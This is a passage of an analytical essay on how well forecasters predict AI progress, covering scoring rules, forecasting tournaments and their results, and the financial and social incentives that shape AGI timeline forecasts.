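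Surveys also found mostly moderate expectations. A month before the statement, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect employment. Eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three gains, according to an excerpt from the newsletter Platformer in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In the autumn, the *Financial Times* surveyed 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* that 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all G20 countries over the next decade, and that the economists did not expect mass unemployment. The two surveys put different questions to different people, so comparing them can't show a trend. The word "significantly" is also vague, since it could mean a rise in growth of half a percentage point or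 of ten points.

Some signers voiced serious worries, but about more familiar dangers. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reported on a 12 November discussion between Krugman, Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, who had also signed. Furman said he was terrified that companies might lay people off because of AI during a recession and never rehire them. He estimated that the AI boom was adding 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to American growth. He wouldn't rule out that the boom was a bubble, but he was wary of his own judgment because he had called Tesla a bubble in 2017. He may have wanted to avoid another embarrassment, or he may have learned from that call that his judgment could be wrong.

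## Scoring forecasters on short-horizon questions

Superforecasters' reputations rest mainly on numerical scores for past forecasts, not on the approval of journal editors or tenure committees. If they face a penalty for radical views about AI, it should come from the scoring rule, the kinds of questions used in tournaments, or the prizes.

### What the Brier score rewards

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

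Suppose the true chance of an event is p and she reports q. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't and she scores q². Her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The second is the added penalty for reporting q, and it is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that her expected score is best when she reports what she believes.

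The scoring rule penalizes a forecaster equally for shading her forecast up or down by the same amount. If she thinks AI has a 30% chance of passing some test by December, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting either 10% or 50% worsens it to 0.25. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses proper scoring rules because they discourage people from shading their forecasts to avoid whichever mistake they would find more distasteful.

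All of this is true on average, over many questions. But real forecasters have answered only a limited number, and when the events are rare, the worse forecaster can easily get the better score.

### How luck favours low probabilities

Take two forecasters who answer a series of independent questions about unlikely events. Each event really has a 5% chance. A always says 1% and B always says 5%, so B is exactly right. Their scores on each question are:

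| Forecaster | Event doesn't happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| A, who says 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| B, who says 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Each time nothing happens, A gains 0.0024 on B. Each time an event happens, B gains 0.0776, which offsets A's gains from about 32 questions without an event. A therefore stays ahead as long as events happen on fewer than 3% of the questions.

After 20 questions, A leads only if no events have occurred, and the chance of that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. After 50 questions, A leads if at most one event has occurred. The chance of none is 7.7% and the chance of exactly one is 20.2%, so A still leads 28% of the time.

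B's average advantage is (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 per question. The difference between their scores has a much larger standard deviation, 0.08 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.0174. After n questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0174/√n. B's advantage equals two standard errors when √n is about 21.8, so it takes around 475 questions to separate them with reasonable confidence.

A third forecaster who always said 9% would be as far off as A and have the same expected score. But she would lead B after 20 questions only 26% of the time, because at least two events would have to occur. So even under a proper rule, a short record on rare events makes an overcautious forecaster look better than she is somewhat more often than it does an overbold one.

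The difference between 1% and 5% matters if these are yearly chances of AGI arriving, because over 25 years they add up to a 22% chance and a 72% chance. Finding out which was right would take 475 yearly results, which is longer than anyone can wait.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI usually aren't. Suppose all 20 depend on whether researchers make one particular breakthrough, so that all 20 events happen or none do. The 20 questions then amount to one, and A leads with a probability of 95%. Even if the correlation between every pair of questions were just 0.01, no number of questions would provide more information about the two forecasters than 100 independent ones. Dozens of tournament questions about AI benchmarks can therefore reveal little more about the forecasters than a few would.

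Switching to logarithmic scoring, which is also proper, helps somewhat. A forecaster who gave an event probability f scores −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. When a rare event happens, A scores 4.6 and B scores 3.0, a much larger proportional gap than 0.98 to 0.90. Separating them would take about 300 independent questions instead of 475.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks and illustrate the problem with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, and the specialists earned better scores. If someone had, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. When an event can happen only once, which group scores better depends on whether it happens.

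### Whether short-range skill carries over to AI

Superforecasters first earned the title in the early 2010s, in tournaments funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Typical questions were about bond yields during a debt crisis or casualties from naval clashes in the South China Sea. On most questions like these, the safest assumption is that little will change before the deadline.

Tournaments could have selected overcautious people by chance, because all the entrants answer the same questions and the same run of outcomes can favor everyone who forecasts cautiously. Suppose each event had a 5% chance of happening, and half the field always said 1% while the other half said 5%. The half that said 1% would still have a 36% chance of filling every top place after 20 questions. But the original tournaments ran for years and covered many subjects, so this kind of luck should mostly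 have evened out. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes superforecasters as surprisingly well calibrated on questions ranging from economic output to elections and pandemics, meaning that events they gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

The more serious possibility is that tournaments selected people who expect little to change, a habit that works well over months but badly over decades. Forecasters could underestimate long-term change without fearing embarrassment, because the mistake can come from poor arithmetic. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance in ten years and a 67% chance in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that when people started with a five-year probability of 10% or more, they usually raised it for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. They may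 have stayed too close to their first answer or expected the risk to fall.

The same study is one of the few tests of forecasts made 25 years ahead. Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. He promised participants anonymity so they wouldn't worry about professional embarrassment. The term "superforecaster" didn't exist yet, but the study compared specialists with well-educated generalists, and most superforecasters are generalists on AI.

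Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, but no better on borders, at 0.097 against 0.092. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and the same co-authors measured how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

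Generalists fell further behind specialists at longer horizons on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on border changes. Tetlock and his co-authors favour an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argued that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders don't easily notice. Specialists can list the technology and motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for too many different reasons to list in the same way.

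AI could resemble either case. Its capabilities have improved fairly steadily as companies used more computing power, and specialists may understand that process better than a good generalist does. But its effect on the economy also depends on laws, habits and investment in thousands of industries, which looks more like the borders case. If that is right, superforecasters' doubts about AI's effect on growth deserve more weight than their doubts about its capabilities.

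The generalists had trouble telling which countries would go nuclear, so they were too cautious about some and not cautious enough about others. They gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 51% to 54% chance of going nuclear over 25 years, while specialists gave 71% to 75%, and all three did. But the generalists also gave Taiwan 7%, while specialists gave 1%, and overall they predicted too much proliferation.

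This study deserves limited weight. Only 15 participants counted as proliferation specialists, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they biased the test by asking easy questions in a calm period. They also chose variables that change slowly, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Transformative AI has no such track record, so we can't use the study to determine whether anyone forecasts it well.

### Scoring questions that nobody can check yet

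A tournament can't pay people in 2027 for accurate forecasts about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to such questions and propose adding reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

In the basic form of this method, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to work hard and aim for the truth, her best prediction of their answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

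Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on an easy answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious modelling, and expect that doing it themselves would lead to the same answer, they have to do it too in order to win.

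Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median, so a forecaster with unusual views can expect a better score if she doesn't report them. If she thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects the other group's median to be 10%, her best answer is 10%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives people a reason to adjust for what they see as others' biases and to ignore evidence that others don't have.

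Honest forecasting is still the best strategy in their model, but the model assumes that forecasters have no shared expectation before they look at the evidence. In the earlier growth example, they shared an expectation of 2%, and one forecaster's evidence of 10% led her to an honest forecast of 4%. Her best guess is that other people's evidence will also average 4%, and they will each give it a weight of 0.25. She should therefore predict that their honest forecasts will average 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.5%. If the others reason in the same way about her, they will all move closer to 2%, and they will reach it unless they care about being right as well as about matching each other. On a subject where most people expect continuity, reciprocal scoring can therefore create the pull towards caution that a proper rule avoids.

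The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share what they know. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so anyone who has read it can assume the other side knows about it too. This should work well for facts, but it is less useful when everyone has heard the argument for fast AI progress and most find it unconvincing.

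Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 the participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told one group that Brier scores would decide its prizes, another that prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On a standardised measure of error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with random prizes. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

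Reciprocal scoring clearly made people try harder than they did with no reward for accuracy. But participants had little reason to expect the superforecasters to be badly wrong about the temperature in three weeks, so the experiment didn't test the case that matters for AI, where someone believes most of the panel is mistaken.

### The tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of the method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted what others would say. They could earn bonuses for predicting others' forecasts accurately and for writing persuasive explanations.

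Keeping the two answers separate removes most of the pressure to conform. The forecaster with the 40% estimate could then enter 40% as her own view and 10% as her prediction of the other forecasters' estimates.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the report *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Very few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even though they were offered money for persuading others. The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source.

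Using that last result to decide whom to trust would favour cautious forecasters, and the institute did plan to study such predictions as an early sign of reliability. But people often assume that others think much as they do, so anyone whose views are close to the middle of the group will predict the group well for that reason alone. In a tournament full of people who expected AGI within five years, the same measure would have favoured people who held that view.

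The peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people with strong fears about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not especially extreme short-run ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Karger and his co-authors suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them soon.

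This runs against the theoretical argument that long horizons should make forecasters conform more, since people here seem to have felt freer to make radical forecasts about distant dates. However, someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, so the pattern is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

Forecasting skill alone can't explain the gap between the two groups, because their members also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. One reader of the announcement also pointed out that half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

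### Prizes for coming first

Many competitions reward a forecaster's place in the rankings instead of her score. The online platform GJ Open, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. The experiment with online participants gave $100 to the five best in each scored group. With a prize like this, an honest forecast can lower a forecaster's chance of winning, even when the underlying score is proper.

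Suppose 100 equally good forecasters all think an AI breakthrough has a 5% chance, and the best Brier score on that one question wins the only prize. If they all report 5%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a random draw. A forecaster who says 0% instead would win outright 95% of the time. But if everyone says 0%, a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by boldly switching to 100%, as in the contest for press attention described earlier. No forecaster gains by switching when about 95 say 0% and five say 100%.

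The median forecast in this example falls from 5% to zero. All 100 forecasters believe the same thing, but a reader would think the field was too cautious from the median, or full of cranks from the five outliers. The effect is much weaker when a contest has many independent questions, because a single gamble rarely decides the winner. It returns if the questions depend on one another, because a forecaster can then bet on fast AI progress in all of them at once.

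### How the forecasts of AI turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
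| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. This is a reason to trust the experts more, but how much more depends on how closely the four results are linked. If the results were independent, and each group's figures came from one person, the four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only between two and four.

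Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters had expected less change than experts in both fields, so they were less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on green technology.

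Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A forecaster who expected very little to happen could therefore have scored well overall while missing the most important development on the list.

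Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI after that. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress. This time, AI scientists and industry leaders were among those who underestimated it, so the mistake was not limited to superforecasters or economists.

### Underestimating AI without being punished for boldness

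The tournament gives some reason to think that participants underestimated AI through ordinary error rather than fear of a penalty for radical forecasts. It paid for accuracy, and one participant recalled his teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames", so a bold forecast carried little risk of public embarrassment. If participants were afraid to predict large changes, they should also have been too pessimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, but they were not. A stigma attached only to AI could explain both results, though it would have had to influence people who were mostly anonymous and paid for accuracy.

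Short-horizon scoring could still have influenced what forecasters believed before they made these forecasts. Someone who has spent years winning tournaments by predicting continuity may have come to expect it, and would report that expectation honestly.

One superforecaster who disagrees with his colleagues gives a similar explanation for their forecasts. In *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor writes that he gave a 49% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and 3% to the slowest. Superforecasters as a group gave the slowest scenario 45%. He thinks the others relied too heavily on the most obvious historical rates and perhaps assumed that progress would stop just before they had to make unusual predictions. He published his dissent under the name he uses for his blog, and he doesn't mention any penalty for disagreeing, though he would have been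 well placed to notice one as the most extreme superforecaster in the survey on this question.

Superforecasters have also been bolder than experts about AI progress in forecasting, the superforecasters' own field. ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests how accurately AI systems forecast. In results that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on this test by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

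Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to a summary that called superforecasters "the most bullish group". Its article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that many of those who gave early dates had also said the milestone wouldn't mean much. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the scores need a statistical adjustment before they can be compared. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where an AI system can gain from having more data without having better judgment.

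Some respondents also noted that the benchmark's organisers test several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually win by luck. If 20 systems were each slightly worse than the superforecasters and had an independent 5% chance of beating them by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. The true figure would probably be lower, because systems that answer the same questions aren't independent.

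Good Judgment has a commercial reason to play down the contest, and it could point out at the time that superforecasters still led the overall table. But its objections are reasonable. They mean that the 2028 date is a forecast of a test result, and someone could expect that result soon and still think AI would lag behind people on difficult geopolitical questions for years. The date does show that superforecasters will predict rapid AI progress when they expect it, even when that progress threatens their own standing.

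### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best short-run forecasters in the 2022 tournament were not consistently more or less worried about AI than the rest. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A consistent difference would have been a reason to move towards the best forecasters' view.

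This result removes a common argument for deferring to superforecasters on AI risk, that their short-run records make their long-run doubts more credible. It doesn't support the more alarmed experts either. The test was weak because 38 questions, many of them linked and many about things that didn't change, are a poor measure of skill. Noise in that measure would push the correlations towards zero even if more skilled forecasters did hold different views.

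The answers about distant risks may themselves be unreliable. A reader of the announcement noted that the public's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by about six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters.

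The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have the better Brier score (0.0001 versus 0.0081), but they will have given that outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. If he has, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did.

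## Incentives to forecast AGI soon

An AI company that told investors AGI was 50 years away would find it harder to raise money. People who distrust forecasts of early AGI often begin with this point, and some make a similar argument about the nonprofits and communities that worry about AI. Such forecasts benefit each of these groups in different ways, but also carry risks for all of them.

### Jessica Taylor's charge

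In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *The AI Timelines Scam* on the forum LessWrong. She argued that money and social pressure were leading people in and around AI to expect AGI too soon. In her account, researchers who say AGI is near can raise more money than those who say it is a century off. People then justify the spending by arguing that DeepMind or China might soon build AGI carelessly, so someone more careful has to build it first.

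She also thought that the field punished its critics. Her example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist whom AI researchers had attacked on Twitter. Marcus says that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, won't be enough for AGI. She also described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them might help somebody build it sooner. Outsiders can't check secret reasons, and an organisation with no good reasons could make the same claim.

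If an organisation would claim to have secret reasons for expecting AGI soon equally often whether those reasons were good or bad, a listener should ignore the claim. But secrecy doesn't prove that the reasons are bad. One commenter pointed out that openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would once have done harm. Another suggested that an organisation could publish its probabilities and say how much of its reasoning it was withholding. Outsiders still couldn't check the withheld reasons, but they could grade the forecast later.

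The evidence about Marcus turned out to be weak. One of the researchers Taylor had quoted, a friend of Marcus, said in a reply that she had left out some context. Taylor later added a link to the reply. He said that Marcus spoke optimistically of AGI in the fairly near future, and that he himself was considerably more sceptical. So at least some of the hostility came from people who expected AGI later than Marcus did, and can't have been a punishment for forecasting late dates.

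The blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, agreed with her that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and many of the people she criticised were professors. He said people on both sides felt silenced, and she had modelled the pressures on only one side. He thought an equally persuasive essay could have described bias toward late dates, so hers shouldn't change anyone's mind. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

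Taylor answered that she couldn't have made an equally strong case for the other side without lying. She accepted that mainstream opinion, which then favoured medium to long timelines, also influenced people. Alexander had also objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. She replied that she didn't know how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, and that his pyramid scheme worked the same way regardless. Her charge therefore covers both forecasts that people knowingly slant and sincere beliefs that incentives have changed, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the other.

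Another commenter thought she had the direction of the incentives wrong. This commenter wrote that AI researchers associated early dates with hype, and that many feared losing funding and credibility if the bubble burst, as had happened before. The examples included a 2018 news report in which Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis said AGI was nowhere close, even though Hassabis ran DeepMind and was well placed to gain from saying the opposite.

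Sarah Constantin extended the charge to nonprofits and academics, who she thought had even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. Universities and think tanks sell advice, and people want more of it when they face great opportunities and risks, though she added that AI might really have both. Her point also applies to economists. John Cochrane similarly suspected that some signers of "We Must Act Now" wanted research money, but that statement gave no date for AGI, and an academic can gain from alarm about AI without forecasting that AGI is near.

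Six years later, a participant in the 2019 discussion admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact and said that the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right that people underrated AI. Even if Taylor was right about every incentive she described, a reader who expected less from AI because of her essay would have ended up with a less accurate forecast.

### What AI companies gain

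Investors pay more for profits that arrive sooner. One who requires a 20% annual return should pay about 58 cents today for a dollar due in three years, but only 6.5 cents for a dollar due in 15. If investors expect AGI in three years instead of 15, the same profits are therefore worth about nine times as much to them today. Forecasting AGI soon also helps a company recruit, because its shares look more valuable and its work more important. It also gives governments a reason to listen to the company's executives.

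These rewards vary widely within a company. A chief executive can raise billions with a convincing forecast. An engineer who says in a survey that AGI is near won't affect the share price, so she gains almost nothing by exaggerating. She may still prefer to believe that her work matters and that her shares will become very valuable.

When Taylor wrote, AI investors were mostly betting on future success. By early 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was in the $10 billion range after growing roughly tenfold a year, the AI Futures Project noted in April. A company with that much revenue has less need to forecast when AGI will arrive to attract investors, though its valuation may still assume that it will arrive by a certain date.

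The same update contains some evidence on whether AI company employees shade their public forecasts. It says that AI company researchers whom its authors respected were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the update did, both in public and in private discussions. Employees who were only repeating a sales pitch should have been more cautious in private. But a conversation with well-known forecasters isn't a confidential survey, and an employee might want to influence what those forecasters publish. The update gives these predictions little weight because many other researchers had longer timelines. It reasonably adds that if nobody at the AI companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a strong reason to think it wouldn't happen.

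Companies have also kept early forecasts from being published. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a well-regarded scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" and promised a sequel about later years. He then joined OpenAI, and the sequel didn't appear while he was there because the company limited his public speculation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. OpenAI may have wanted to present early dates in its own words.

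The conduct of company leaders in 2026 supports both sides. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. In Taylor's account, early dates and fear of rivals are reasons to spend more and go faster. Amodei used the prospect of powerful AI to argue for going slower, which would reduce his company's growth if others agreed. This makes it less likely that he was only pretending to expect powerful AI soon. However, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed on its own only to the evaluators. Slowing down, the larger sacrifice, depended on its competitors, and a coordinated slowdown could suit a company that is already near the front. Saying that a product is too powerful to develop at full speed also helps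 to advertise it.

A company's enthusiasm can influence outside forecasts through data as well as opinions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project drew on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. Their estimates had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo thought the employees were probably exaggerating but still found the trend informative.

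His model tracks the extra speed, meaning the speedup minus one, which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees had reported twice the true extra speed in both surveys, the real figures would have been 0.125 and 1.5, still a twelvefold rise. Only a growing exaggeration would distort the trend. If employees had been accurate in the first survey and reported twice the true figure in the second, the extra speed would have doubled every 2.7 months instead of every two. A bigger problem is that the two surveys weren't comparable, since the first selected 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

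Kokotajlo used more cautious numbers: a speedup of 2 at the time, with the extra speed doubling every five months, and an automated coder at a speedup of 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from a speedup of 1.5 would delay the result by only five months. But if the extra speed doubled every ten months, the automated coder would take 42 months. So a company that overestimates how useful its AI is today distorts this kind of forecast much less than one that overestimates the rate of improvement.

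### Grants, urgency and who joins

AI safety nonprofits need grants, and donors have more reason to give now if AGI is near. Many of these nonprofits rely on funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers. *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers* describes people who find it easier to defer to funders and community leaders than to challenge them. It also describes groups that think they can't raise money elsewhere, though its author doubts that they are usually right.

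Forecasts of early AGI do seem to affect which projects funders like. An advocate of research on enhancing human intelligence, which would take decades to pay off, wrote of discussing it with more than five funders in and around the movement, all of whom said it didn't matter because timelines were short. Anyone who wants a grant from these funders has a reason to propose work that pays off quickly, and perhaps to appear to share their timelines. However, a defender of short timelines argued that funders tend to be generalists who trust economic arguments, and so react too slowly to technical evidence that AGI is close.

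An organisation can also concentrate on early AGI without thinking it likely. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of AGI within five years and believes its work would do three times as much good in that case. If it divides its effort in proportion to probability times usefulness, it splits it 0.3 × 3 to 0.7 × 1, so 56% goes to the early case. Someone who inferred its beliefs from its projects would wrongly conclude that it expected AGI within five years.

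People in the field disagree about that multiplier. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* argued that work aimed at early AGI does more good because few others have prepared for it, the world will have changed less by then, and an early arrival would be more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether this advantage exists. If it doesn't, the organisation should spend only 30% of its effort on the early case. The forecast should be the same either way, because the usefulness of preparing for a date doesn't affect how likely AGI is to arrive then.

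Selection probably matters more than grants. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 graduates with relevant skills, 200 expect AGI within ten years. If 5% of those 200 and 1% of the other 800 go into AI safety, the field gains ten people who expect AGI within ten years and eight who don't. People who expect AGI that soon are then 56% of the entrants, compared with 20% of the graduates, even though nobody has changed or misreported their views.

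In 2021, Lifland expected AGI around 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI and AI safety were biased or selected toward short timelines, as he recalls in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). He badly underestimated AI progress over the next year.

Selection can also affect which arguments get made. One sceptic observed that an intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI was coming, and that no comparable community had put as much effort into the other side. Someone who reads everything will then find more good arguments for early dates, even if equally good arguments against them remain undiscovered. A reply pointed out that academics win praise for showing the limits of current AI, so the other side gets more effort than it seems to. But such work often describes the weaknesses of existing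 systems and provides little evidence about when someone will overcome them.

### Status and dissent inside the community

In April 2025 one critic of effective altruism wrote that the people most focused on near-term AGI seemed insular and intolerant of disagreement, like a group "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". Another critic felt alienated from the movement as AGI came to dominate its discussions. If people who doubt that AGI will arrive soon leave for this reason, those who stay will agree with each other more than the original members did.

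Readers argued with the first critic's post in detail, and one offered to bet up to $10,000 on AI's effects. That shows a dissenter could get a hearing in public, but it doesn't show how much it would hurt an applicant to voice the same doubts in a job interview at a safety organisation.

Members of these communities have also argued over whether people who give early dates have thought much about them. One wrote that many people with short timelines repeat good arguments that played no part in forming their view, and can't discuss them in any depth. Others replied that most people normally get most of their beliefs from arguments they didn't invent. Both sides could be right, but if a hundred people have adopted their dates from the same five researchers, their forecasts reflect the judgment of about five people.

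Lifland's account gives direct evidence of this kind of influence. Between January and the middle of 2024, his median forecast for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He might have learned good arguments from them or just moved toward their estimates. Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first on a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, so it seems that even forecasters with good short-run records can be influenced by their peers.

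Published forecasts may be more restrained than conversation. One participant in a debate about timelines remarked that timeline models sometimes give later dates than people at AI companies and Bay Area house parties seem to expect. Early dates don't always serve an organisation's interests. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, complained that timelines get far too much attention, frighten newcomers and lead people to abandon good projects that might not peak until 2029.

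Social pressure in the same circles may once have favored cautious forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report put the median for transformative AI at about 2050. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, suggested that social pressure might have fixed the answer in advance, so that if one number had been corrected, others would have been adjusted to keep the result sounding reasonable. The commenter thought the same might explain why Joe Carlsmith's report gave only a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. Cotra and Carlsmith were evidently willing to revise their estimates in public, as both later did, although by then bolder numbers had also become easier to defend. If the commenter is right, the community rewarded forecasts that its members and audience found reasonable, which meant late dates in 2020 and early ones in 2025.

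### What an early date can cost

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that people used to demand a lot of evidence for early AGI dates. A 2016 post took 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. That claim has since become unremarkable among people who follow AI closely, but not everywhere. According to a reader of Toner's essay, when someone asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon take over their jobs, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have known the latest AI systems, or people in AI may not have known how hard physics is. Either way, a physicist in that room who expected AGI by 2030 would have had a reason to keep quiet.

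A failed early forecast can also harm people who never made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, thought that the title *AI 2027* gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, at the expense of others who work on the problem. Another critic predicted that by 2028 people would either have forgotten the scenario or be using its failure to dismiss more plausible warnings. A government adviser who heard "by 2027" and saw nothing happen may give less time to the next person who says "by 2035". Because the forecaster who named 2027 gets the publicity while everyone else shares the loss of trust, the penalty does less to restrain any one forecaster. Colleagues who expect to share the loss do have a reason to object.

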